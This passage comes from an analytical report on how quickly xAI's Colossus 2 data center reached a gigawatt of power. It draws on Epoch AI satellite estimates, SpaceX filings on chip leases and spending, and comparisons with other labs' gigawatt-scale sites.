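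An analyst first finds the cooling equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, cooling towers form rectangular clusters with round fan openings several feet wide. Air-cooled chillers look like boxes or shipping containers, and the small fans on top are clear only in images where each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters. Backup generators also stand in rows, but they have no fans.

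The analyst then multiplies the number of units by the heat each can remove. For the 121 chillers of September 2025, this gave 200 megawatts.

The least certain figure is the heat each cooling unit removes, because a cooler removes more heat when its fans turn faster and a still image doesn't show their speed. Epoch AI says equipment specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. But its estimates were almost exact at the two sites where its researchers knew the real cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where they had some other figure to compare with.

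Cold air takes more heat from a warm coil, so the same cooling equipment can remove more heat in January than in July. This is why Epoch AI mentioned winter. Satellite images also don't show equipment that is indoors, which usually includes water-cooled chillers, and more equipment can arrive between images.

None of this is enough to make Musk's claim true. A site with a gigawatt of facility power has about 770 megawatts of IT power at typical overhead, but even double the estimated cooling capacity would be only 700 megawatts.

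The electricity supply implies a similar figure to the coolers, although the turbines and coolers are separate equipment on different sites. In February 2026 the Southaven plant had 27 turbines with a combined capacity of about 495 megawatts, and Colossus 2 had almost no grid power. After overhead, 495 megawatts can run about 380 megawatts of computing. Batteries could not have added to this for long, since they only return electricity that the turbines have already produced.

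Even if Musk was counting both Colossus sites, the total was still short of a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts of IT power. Together with the 350 megawatts at Colossus 2, that comes to about 900 megawatts of facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead.

SpaceX's own filing is the strongest evidence against Musk's claim. It lists a first cluster of 210 megawatts and a second of 220 megawatts. Even if both were already running in January, the site would have reached only about 640 megawatts, including networking and cooling. Musk may have been describing the site's planned size or the equipment xAI had ordered, but xAI did not yet have a working gigawatt cluster.

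### When the site passed a gigawatt

Epoch AI has since published estimates for Colossus 2 by date, based on satellite and drone images and company disclosures. The last row below comes from a newer Epoch AI count. Facility power figures assume the typical overhead of 1.3.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power | Days since land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 311 MW | 319 |
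| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 637 MW | 402 |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,230 MW | 472 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,620 MW | about 635 |

The January figure is lower than 350 megawatts because it counts only the cluster that was probably running. xAI had already started installing cooling for the next cluster.

By April the first array of dry coolers was working. A second array, with larger fans, was about half built, and xAI was starting on a third beside another building. By mid-June the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900.

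Facility power therefore passed a gigawatt between 6 April and 15 June, 402 to 472 days after land clearing began. If it grew steadily between those dates, it reached a gigawatt around 19 May, but capacity at this scale tends to be added in large steps. The date range is the same with an overhead factor of 1.2, which gives 588 megawatts in April and 1,135 in June, or 1.4, which gives 686 and 1,324.

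The start of that range is more certain than the end. Even if the April estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, Epoch AI's usual margin of error, facility power was still only about 890 megawatts. But if the June estimate was too high by the same factor, facility power was about 880 megawatts and xAI had not yet reached a gigawatt.

The June estimate also depends on SpaceX's filing, which describes a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. The 456-megawatt increase between April and June is exactly 400 megawatts plus the usual 14% for other computing equipment. The cooling and generation figures are a better check because they come from what was visible at the site, and either one would put facility power above 1.1 gigawatts.

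Visible equipment does not prove that the GPUs were running. For example, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI first credited OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 600 megawatts from 1 April 2026, then moved the date to late May after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were working on 22 April. A similar delay at Colossus 2 would push the gigawatt date into August. An earlier Epoch AI list had Colossus 2 reaching its June size on 1 July.

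Whichever date is right, the expansion took longer than some outsiders had expected. SemiAnalysis had thought a gigawatt was possible three months after the first 200 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Reaching a gigawatt took between five and a half and eight months, counting from 19 October 2025, when the site looked ready to run its first cluster.

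### The second cluster in 64 days

SpaceX says it brought the second cluster, with 110,000 GB300s, online in 64 days. It does not say what events marked the start and end of that period, or of the 91 days for the first cluster.

Epoch AI matches this cluster to its image of 6 April. If the 64 days ended then, they began on 1 February. By then xAI had almost finished the first array of dry coolers and installed more chillers, batteries and turbines, so the 64 days leave out much of the preparation. Counting from 19 October to 6 April gives 169 days.

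The cluster could have been ready some weeks before the April image, but it was probably not complete in January. With the first cluster running at full load, 350 megawatts of cooling left enough capacity for about 49,000 GB300s, less than half of the 110,000.

Sixty-four days is a believable installation time. The GPUs fill about 1,530 racks, so crews would have installed 24 a day, compared with 17 a day for the first cluster if the 91 days cover the same work. The crews were also familiar with the racks by then.

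The first cluster took 233 days from first visible work to apparent readiness. The second took at most 169 days from that point, about a quarter less for the same number of GPUs. SpaceX's figures, which drop from 122 days to 91 and then 64, suggest a larger improvement.

### Adding up SpaceX's gigawatt

SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatts of nameplate compute draw on 31 March 2026 for both Colossus sites together, including GPUs not yet running. The clusters that SpaceX had described as online by then add up to less than a gigawatt.

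The table shows the sum with and without networking and other equipment because SpaceX's measure could either include or exclude them. The server figure for Colossus 1 is its estimated IT power divided by 1.14.

| | Servers only | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 298 MW | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 220 MW | 251 MW |
| Total | 728 MW | 830 MW |
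| Missing from 1.0 GW | 272 MW | 170 MW |

Rounding could explain some of the gap, since the true figure may have been as low as 950 megawatts, but at least 120 megawatts would remain unexplained.

The rest was probably hardware for the next phase. The missing power is enough to run 75,000 to 136,000 GB300s, or between a third and three fifths of the 220,000 that SpaceX planned to add. At earlier stages, xAI had installed racks before their power or cooling was ready, and it could have done so again.

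Leaving GPUs idle would have been expensive. The estimated cost of Colossus 2 rose by $17.2 billion when it gained 220,000 GPUs, or about $78,000 per GPU including its share of the site. At that price, the idle GPUs would have represented $6 billion to $11 billion of equipment. A company would normally try to avoid this, so some of those GPUs may have been running by the end of March, in which case the satellite-based estimate for April is too low.

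The later figures show a similar gap. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June and 1.7 on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). If these totals still cover only the two sites, subtracting 0.3 gigawatts for Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 gigawatts at Colossus 2 in June and 1.4 in September.

The June figure is almost exactly what 550,000 GPUs would draw. Cleanview also lists roughly 550,000 GPUs for the site, beside a satellite image from May, though it may have taken the number from Musk's plan. The mid-June estimate of 946 megawatts assumes 440,000 GPUs. Epoch AI did not raise its estimate to the level of 550,000 GPUs until November. Some of that delay could be the time xAI needed to start the hardware, and some the time outsiders needed to notice.

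There are therefore several defensible dates for the gigawatt, all of them later than Musk's.

| What counts | When it reached a gigawatt | Days since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites, GPUs installed | by 31 March 2026 | 396 |
| Both sites, facility power | by 6 April | 402 |
| Colossus 2, facility power | 6 April to 15 June | 402 to 472 |
| Colossus 2, GPUs installed | by 30 June | 487 |
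| Colossus 2, IT power | 15 June to late November | 472 to about 635 |

Facility power is the fairest of these measures for comparing sites, because Epoch AI uses it for its gigawatt threshold. By IT power, Colossus 2 may not have been the first to reach a gigawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed a gigawatt on 19 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, while Colossus 2 was still at an estimated 946 megawatts in early November.

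These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI says large AI data centers use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, Colossus 2 was drawing 740 to 980 megawatts in mid-June.

Calling Colossus 2 a "gigawatt training cluster" is also a stronger claim than calling it a gigawatt data center. By the time the site was large enough, xAI was no longer its only user. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic, which was due to start there in June, and the coding company Cursor. No public evidence shows xAI running a single training job on a gigawatt of GPUs.

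### Five buildings and 660,000 more GPUs

xAI has expanded Colossus 2 mainly by adding buildings. The first addition was the Southaven building it bought in December 2025, which Musk named Macrohardrr. He said it would take xAI's training compute to almost two gigawatts, as Abdullahi reported, and gave no date.

In late September 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s and would add another 660,000 GB300s by the end of the year in three equal batches. The first was due that weekend, the second at the end of November and the third by the end of December, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He also said that bringing so much computing online quickly was extremely difficult.

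*Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that he announced two more Southaven sites at the end of October. One, Gun Range, was a training center for police and firefighters. The other, Spam, has a warehouse that stored the canned meat. ServerNews gives the number of GPUs planned for each building, and these numbers closely fit the September schedule.

| Building | Construction | Planned GPUs | Musk's date |
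|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | converted warehouse | 330,000 | running by September 2026 |
| Macrohardrr | converted warehouse | 220,000 | running by September 2026 |
| Minihard | new building | 220,000 | weekend of 26 September |
| Gun Range | two new one-story buildings | about 420,000 with Spam | end of November |
| Spam | converted warehouse | about 420,000 with Gun Range | December |

The first two buildings account for the 550,000 GPUs that Musk said were running. All five would hold about 1.2 million. xAI plans to use Gun Range for training and Spam for inference (running finished models for users).

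Minihard and Gun Range are new construction, whereas xAI had started every earlier cluster in an existing building. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that xAI finished Minihard in about five months, and they expect Gun Range to take about four. Lovely's figure for an ordinary shell is 18 to 24 months. If the Minihard and Gun Range times hold up, starting in an existing building saves xAI much less time than it did in 2024.

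The comparison needs care because a finished building may still lack racks, power or cooling. SemiAnalysis, the three authors' firm, says that on 14 September, before any of the halls had started to rise, it identified more than two gigawatts of new sites at Colossus 2 and in Texas. If Gun Range was among them, Musk's deadline left only 11 weeks to put up the halls, fill them and start the GPUs.

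xAI may have gained some of its speed by starting construction before it had permits. Mississippi says xAI's subsidiary began building at three sites without water permits, and the state sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, about $6.1 million in total, according to ServerNews. At the maximum rate, that is 244 days of work, or an average of about 81 per site. The fine would be trivial compared with the revenue from opening a site this large almost three months sooner.

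### Announced and observed dates

xAI has met at least one of its targets. Epoch AI concluded that the company completed the 220,000-GPU phase described in the filing on time. Musk's own dates have been less reliable.

| Announcement | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: almost 2 GW of training compute with the third building | no date | 1.7 GW installed by 30 September 2026 |
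| January 2026: a gigawatt at Colossus 2 | 17 January | facility power passed 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June |
| January 2026: 1.5 GW | April | about 1.2 GW of facility power in mid-June and 1.6 GW by late November |
| September 2026: 220,000 more GB300s | weekend of 26 September | about 150,000 installed in the whole third quarter |
| September 2026: a second 220,000 | end of November | not visible in the late-November estimate |
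| September 2026: a third 220,000 | end of December | not yet due |
| October 2026: 2.5 to 3 GW installed | end of December | not yet due |

The September batch of 220,000 GPUs is the easiest to check against SpaceX's accounts. Nameplate compute draw rose from 1.4 to 1.7 gigawatts between the end of June and the end of September, enough for about 150,000 GB300s, or 200,000 with the most favorable rounding. So even if xAI installed nothing else in those three months, it had probably not finished installing the batch by 30 September, let alone switched all the GPUs on.

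The November batch also looks late. Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1,246 megawatts is what Musk's original 550,000 GPUs would need, and its estimate of computing capacity implies only slightly more, about 580,000. Musk had planned to have 990,000 by then. However, images can be weeks old when analysts use them, and this estimate has trailed SpaceX's figures all year.

In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power around 25 February 2027, when it expected the third building to be complete. Musk's schedule had that building running five months earlier. The projection predates the announcement of Gun Range and Spam, so it is likely to rise.

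On 20 October, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, forecast close to 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that month and 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, EconoTimes reported. His year-end forecast agrees with Musk's plan, since 1.2 million GPUs plus Colossus 1 would come to about 2.7 gigawatts. The table converts that forecast into racks of 72 GPUs, assuming all the growth comes from GB300s.

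| Period | GPUs added | Racks per day |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster, 91 days | 110,000 | 17 |
| Second cluster, 64 days | 110,000 | 24 |
| April to June 2026 | about 200,000 | 31 |
| July to September 2026 | about 150,000 | 23 |
| October to December 2026, forecast | 400,000 to 650,000 | 60 to 98 |

xAI has become faster at installing racks, but it would have to at least double its best quarter. It appears to be short of people for this. In early October SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven, preferably with construction experience. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is also trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers.

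Electricity may be a harder limit. With networking and cooling, 1.2 million GPUs at Colossus 2 would need about 3.5 gigawatts at full load. The temporary turbines could produce about 1.8 gigawatts in July, before xAI was due to start removing them, and the new grid link is to add almost 1 gigawatt, according to the post by Musk that Voltgrid News reported. Together they would supply about 2.8 gigawatts, enough to run that many GPUs at 80% of capacity with no turbines in reserve.

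## How xAI got and paid for the chips

The warehouse and land were a tiny part of the cost of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimates work out at $78,000 to $83,000 per GPU, including a share of the site's cost. At that rate, the 1.2 million GPUs planned there would cost more than $90 billion.

### Getting chips from Nvidia

Nvidia designs its GPUs and has other companies manufacture them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers and sell the servers to data center owners. When Nvidia can't meet demand, it allocates chips among its customers. A buyer therefore needs a share of Nvidia's supply and a server maker that can build the racks in time. xAI used both Dell and Supermicro for the first 100,000 GPUs, so it had a second supplier if one fell behind.

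xAI has said little about its orders beyond the number and type of chips in each cluster. The best public clue for Colossus 2 is a Bloomberg report from February 2025 that Dell was close to selling xAI more than $5 billion of servers with GB200 chips, for delivery that year. If that order was for the 110,000 GPUs in the first cluster, it comes to at least $45,000 each. The first racks appeared in the warehouse about five months later.

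Musk could also swap chip orders between his companies, whereas most AI companies have no sister company to swap with. CNBC reported in June 2024 that, according to an Nvidia memo from December 2023, he was diverting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, his social media company, and Tesla would get the same number from X's later orders. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. X merged with xAI in March 2025, but there is no public evidence that these chips went to Colossus 1, which had no building when the memo was written.

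SpaceX's accounts give some idea of how much a buyer must commit before delivery. At the end of 2025, the company had $25.5 billion of commitments it could not cancel, about $19.6 billion for radio spectrum and the other $5.9 billion for AI infrastructure, cloud computing and other services. In the next three months, its AI business alone spent $7.7 billion on capital equipment. At least some of that money must have gone to orders that SpaceX could still cancel at the end of 2025, to new orders, or to equipment that had already arrived.

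xAI seems to have financed part of the build by paying suppliers after they delivered. SpaceX owed suppliers $11.8 billion at the end of December, nearly as much as its AI business had spent on equipment all year. The filing doesn't divide that amount between rockets, satellites and AI, but by the end of March the accounts also included $2.7 billion of "accrued infrastructure purchases", meaning purchases recorded but not yet paid for.

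### Chips usually arrived before the power

At most stages, xAI had GPUs on site before it could run them all.

| Stage | Chips | Power and cooling | Which was ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 | first rack around 3 July 2024 | power for a quarter to a third of them on 22 July | probably chips |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 | probably installed by December 2024 | probably enough turbines by late November | about the same time |
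| Colossus 2, first cluster | mostly installed by 30 September 2025 | turbines looked connected by 19 October | chips, by a few weeks |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | online by 6 April 2026 | spare cooling for about 49,000 GPUs in mid-January | unclear |
| Colossus 2, next phase | 75,000 to 136,000 GPUs apparently installed by 31 March 2026 | enough for the whole phase by mid-June | chips |

The main exception may have been late 2025, when xAI still had to raise money for more chips, as SemiAnalysis had noted. Around October, xAI had about 100,000 GB200s online and planned to add 200,000 more chips over the next few months, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*. By early April it had added only about 110,000. Power and cooling could also explain the delay, since neither was ready for 200,000 more GPUs in January.

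### Selling shares and borrowing

xAI paid for Colossus 1 largely by selling shares. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $13.8 billion from outside investors in three rounds, known as Series A, B and C. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X as well as xAI, had capital spending of $5.6 billion that year.

In 2025, xAI sold $4.4 billion of Series D shares to outside investors and about $2 billion more to SpaceX, which did not yet own it. By the end of December, investors had also bought $13.5 billion of Series E, the $20 billion round of January 2026, so much of the money was available before the second cluster went online. Tesla agreed in January to invest another $2 billion. SpaceX bought xAI before that deal closed, so Tesla received SpaceX shares instead.

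xAI also borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, weeks before the first racks appeared at Colossus 2. It was an expensive loan, with interest of around 12.5% a year, but borrowing became much cheaper over the following months.

| When | Type of borrowing | Amount | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | finance leases | $1.7 billion | 22.6% |
| June 2025 | xAI loans and notes | $5 billion | about 12.5% |
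| November 2025 to March 2026 | first two chip leases from Valor | $9.0 billion still owed on 31 March | roughly 8 to 11% |
| March 2026 | SpaceX bridge loan | $20 billion | 4.6% |

The filing doesn't identify the equipment behind the 2024 leases. SpaceX is writing it off over about five years, which would be a normal useful life for servers. The interest rate on the Valor leases is an estimate based on $186 million of interest in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate is a range because the second lease began partway through the quarter.

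The merger with SpaceX is the most likely reason for the last drop. A month after the merger, SpaceX took out the bridge loan and used most of it to repay the older debts of xAI and X. Repaying xAI's $5 billion of debt early cost $739 million in penalties. The new loan saves nearly $400 million a year in interest on that $5 billion, so SpaceX would need almost two years to recover the penalties.

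### How a chip lease works

Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Musk's companies, arranged xAI's chip leases. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, is on SpaceX's board. An early financing plan involved up to $12 billion of debt, according to Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*. By October 2025 the plan had grown to $20 billion, with about $7.5 billion from investors and up to $12.5 billion of debt, Verdict reported.

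For example, in one $5.4 billion purchase under this plan, Valor set up a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure to own the chips. Nvidia invested in the fund, so it helped pay for its own products. Bloomberg's sources put Nvidia's total investment at up to $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal*.

The investment company Apollo then led $3.5 billion of financing, as tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* reports. That left about $1.9 billion, or 35% of the price, for the fund's investors to cover. If xAI stopped paying and the fund had to sell the chips, those investors would lose money before the lenders did.

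The fund used the money to buy GB200s and other computing equipment, which it leased to an xAI subsidiary. Under the "triple net" lease, xAI pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. The price closely matches the $5,365 million of debt that SpaceX recorded for a lease it signed in January 2026, but Apollo may have been describing the first lease, from late 2025, which began at about $5.3 billion. xAI will pay $6,633 million over the life of the January lease, about 24% more than it financed.

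If the lease lasts five years, as Verdict reported for the overall plan, the payments average $3.6 million a day. xAI owes this rent whether or not the chips have power, so a month's delay in connecting turbines would waste about $110 million.

When the lease ends, xAI can buy the chips. If it no longer needs them, the fund can lease or sell them to someone else, according to Longport. The filing says SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments on all three of xAI's leases with Valor, so SpaceX would still owe the rent if chip prices collapsed. The filing therefore doesn't support Longport's claim that the deal moves most of the risk to Valor.

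SpaceX also accounts for the first two lease deals as loans, describing them as "failed sale-leasebacks". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells something it owns and rents it back. The sale "fails" when the seller keeps so much control of the asset that accountants treat the money as borrowed. The chips and the debt therefore both stay on SpaceX's balance sheet.

The dates suggest that xAI used the first lease to recover money it had already spent. It signed the lease on 12 October 2025 and completed the deal in November, by which time most of the first cluster's GPUs were probably in the building. The filing doesn't specify which chips the lease covers, but $5.3 billion is roughly what 110,000 GB200s would cost at the price implied by the reported Dell deal. xAI could put the proceeds toward its next chips.

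The second lease followed in January and the third on 24 April, roughly one for each stage of Colossus 2. Payments on all three total $20.2 billion, close to the $20 billion in the October reports. That total includes interest, so Valor has paid less than $20 billion for the equipment.

### What xAI has spent

SpaceX's AI business spent more on capital equipment in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

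| Period | AI capital spending | SpaceX total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $20.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $14 billion (estimate) | $18.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $15 billion (estimate) | $19.6 billion |

*SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives the second-quarter total, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the third-quarter total. The AI estimates for those quarters assume that AI's share of spending stayed at 76%, as in the first quarter.

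These accounts provide a rough check on Epoch AI's cost estimates. From April 2025 to March 2026, SpaceX's AI capital spending was $17.9 billion. In roughly the same period, xAI brought about 250,000 GPUs online at the two sites, which would have cost around $20 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The two figures are reasonably close, though SpaceX's counts only cash paid, so it leaves out equipment that had arrived but not yet been paid for. It also includes some chips that were not yet running.

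xAI may have paid somewhat less than the spending figures suggest. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX received about $1.2 billion more in product rebates than a year earlier. It lists them separately from capital spending and doesn't say who paid them. Suppliers of AI hardware seem likely, given how much SpaceX was buying from them.

SpaceX's plan for the end of 2026 appears to require more money than the company is expected to spend. Gerut cites forecasts of about $70 billion in capital spending for SpaceX this year. It had spent $48 billion by September, which leaves $22 billion for the fourth quarter. The capacity that SpaceX's chief financial officer forecast for December implies 400,000 to 650,000 more GPUs, which would cost $31 billion to $51 billion. Supplier credit could cover some of the difference, and SpaceX may have already bought some of the equipment. Otherwise, it will have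 to spend much more than analysts expect or install fewer GPUs.

### The deleted $2.7 million per megawatt

The early draft of SpaceX's filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which is too low to have included the chips. Epoch AI's figure of $9.1 billion for the first cluster is about $43 million per megawatt when divided by the 210 megawatts SpaceX stated, or $38 million per megawatt of IT power. JLL's industry figures add up to as much as $36 million per megawatt, including $11.3 million for the building, which is the only part comparable to the draft's figure.

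Morningstar left out the chips when it argued that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the two clusters' 430 megawatts would have cost $1.16 billion, slightly less than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay for computing. But Anthropic is paying mainly for the use of the chips, and with those included the two clusters cost closer to $18 billion, or more than 14 months of that rent before paying for electricity. Recovering the cost would take even longer than that, because the rent covers about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, according to Fortune (2026), and the two clusters have only 220,000.

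The $2.7 million probably excludes the rented turbines, and perhaps the batteries too. SpaceX bought $506 million of Megapack batteries from Tesla in 2025. If all of them went to these two clusters, they would have cost $1.2 million per megawatt. If the $2.7 million included them, that would leave $1.5 million for the chillers, pipes, electrical work and everything else needed to turn a warehouse into a data center.

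SpaceX has not explained why it deleted the number. Construction may well have been cheap, since xAI started with a warehouse, but any saving on the building has only a small effect on the total. Even if xAI saved the full $8.6 million per megawatt compared with JLL's benchmark, it would have cut the cost of the first cluster by about $1.8 billion, or a sixth.

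## How long other labs' gigawatt sites took

Starting with an existing warehouse probably saved xAI more time than money. We can estimate how much time by looking at four other large sites that companies built mostly from empty land: Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses; OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas; Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta; and Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

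The table measures each build from the first visible land clearing, as Epoch AI does. "First computing" is the earliest date on which, according to Epoch AI, the site had working chips, and the megawatts beside it are IT power. The gigawatt date is the first for which Epoch AI estimates facility power of at least a gigawatt. For Colossus 2, the table uses 15 June, the later end of the range, to be consistent with the other sites' dates.

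| Site | Land clearing | First computing | Days | 1 GW of facility power | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025, 239 MW | 233 | 15 June 2026 | 472 |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025, 398 MW | 500 | 23 March 2026 | 773 |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025, 103 MW | 483 | about 1 November 2026 | 884 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 October 2025, 321 MW | 919 | not reached | |
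| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 14 October 2025, 76 MW | 1,279 | not reached | |

### New Carlisle: a gigawatt without a gas plant

Amazon's site is the closest rival to Colossus 2. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the same seven buildings took 16 months.

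Most of the difference comes from the start date, since Amazon began clearing land seven months before September. The rest comes from the end date. Epoch AI had no direct sign that the buildings were running in June 2025, but chose that date because all seven roofs had been complete for more than five months. If the seven-month claim is right, the buildings opened in April and Epoch AI's date is two or three months late.

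The number of chips is more certain. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That was around half of the million that Anthropic's Claude was using by the end of the month, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). The rest were in other states.

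Amazon then opened more buildings in batches. IT power rose to 626 megawatts in December 2025 and 910 in March 2026. The March figure is equivalent to about 1,090 megawatts of facility power, assuming Epoch AI's usual overhead for Amazon. Two more buildings brought IT power to an estimated 1,037 megawatts on 19 October, and another 14 should raise it to 1,925 by March 2028.

These estimates are harder to check than those for Colossus 2. Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and has no visible chillers or cooling towers, so Epoch AI can't use its cooling model there and relies instead on filings, chip efficiency, the dates the roofs went on, and reporting by others.

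The satellite timeline shows backup generators and the foundations of a substation but no power plant, so the site apparently runs on the grid. The generators may have delayed Amazon. In February 2026, Epoch AI thought five buildings were probably not running yet, because a few of their generators looked incomplete.

### Abilene: eight buildings, two at a time

At Abilene, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each of the eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, about a year after land clearing began, and the first building was fully running around 26 September.

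Epoch AI assumes the building holds 50,000 GB200s, or about 690 racks. Oracle would have had to install six to eight racks a day to fill it in that time. xAI averaged 17 a day for its first cluster at Colossus 2, if SpaceX's 91-day figure covers the same work.

The second building followed in December 2025, two more in May 2026 and another two by September. The September figure is the most reliable, because an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Based on how long earlier buildings took, Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts.

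The date for reaching a gigawatt depends on the estimated facility power per building, which Epoch AI put at 147 megawatts after comparing six sources. At that figure, six buildings total 882 megawatts, so the site needed a seventh to pass a gigawatt.

Construction of the buildings probably limited how fast Abilene was built more than electricity did. The plan was to start on gas and add grid power later, but the site already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. Only five of the ten gas turbines were in place when the first building opened. By March 2026 the gas plant looked complete and a second, one-gigawatt substation was well advanced, but the sixth building still had no chillers.

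SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI took six months and that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15, a comparison Bisnow repeated. Epoch AI's dates give 233 days for the first 239 megawatts at Colossus 2 and 572 days for the first 206 at Abilene. Both builds took longer than SemiAnalysis said, but xAI was about two and a half times as fast in both sets of figures.

### Fairwater Atlanta: large, but under a gigawatt

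The developer QTS built the Fairwater site in Fayetteville, Georgia, with Microsoft as its tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing to April 2023, the first pair of working buildings to October 2025 and the second pair to June 2026. The four buildings together have 636 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 760 to 890 megawatts of facility power.

Epoch AI projects no further growth at Fairwater Atlanta, so it may never be a gigawatt site. Two more building shells are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

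The 30 months before computing began may be a poor measure of how fast Microsoft can build, because developers often prepare land before they know exactly what a tenant wants, and QTS may have done so here. The second pair of buildings gives some evidence about the last stage alone. One of them had a finished roof and all its mechanical equipment by 13 February 2026, and Epoch AI judged it operational four months later.

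According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*, Microsoft relies on the grid without backup generators and keeps its demand steady with software, GPU controls and on-site energy storage. It also has less need for a gigawatt in one place. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets Fairwater sites in different states work on the same training job.

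### Prometheus: finished tents waiting for power

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus is still below one gigawatt, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it in July 2025 as the world's first AI supercluster of more than a gigawatt.

Meta's Prometheus site combines ordinary data centers, buildings leased from other companies and large weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* starts its timeline in April 2022, when the land for the first two buildings was cleared. Meta started much of the site later, but measuring from that date makes Prometheus look like the slowest of the five builds.

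The tents are a better measure of Meta's speed. Meta began clearing land for the northern group around 1 June 2025, and at least one tent had a finished roof by 14 October. City permits show that work on the southern row began between April and August 2025, according to Baxtel's *Prometheus 8*. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Meta used prefabricated power and cooling modules and left out backup diesel generators, accepting less protection against outages to build faster.

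The tents then had to wait for power. Two off-grid gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, are to supply them, each rated at 200 megawatts. According to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, the state approved the southern plant on 9 June 2025 and construction began that month. Each plant needs 15 turbines and 15 piston engines installed.

An infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 shows that the computing in use closely tracked the available power. Turbines totaling about 139 megawatts were running at the southern plant, or 69% of its rated capacity, and heat was coming from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents, or 67%. The 12 northern tents looked finished, but drone footage from earlier that month showed no turbines running at the northern plant.

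Epoch AI estimated the whole site's IT power at 471 megawatts that day. Its latest estimate is 676 megawatts, based on the assumption that both plants were fully running by 30 November. With typical overhead added, its projections show Prometheus passing a gigawatt of facility power around April 2027.

### The forecasts from November 2025

Epoch AI's November 2025 comparison, *Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less*, covers five sites, none of which had reached a gigawatt of facility power by then. Their forecast times from first construction to a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with Colossus 2 the fastest at 12 months.

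| Site | Epoch AI's forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 6 April to 15 June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | not reached |
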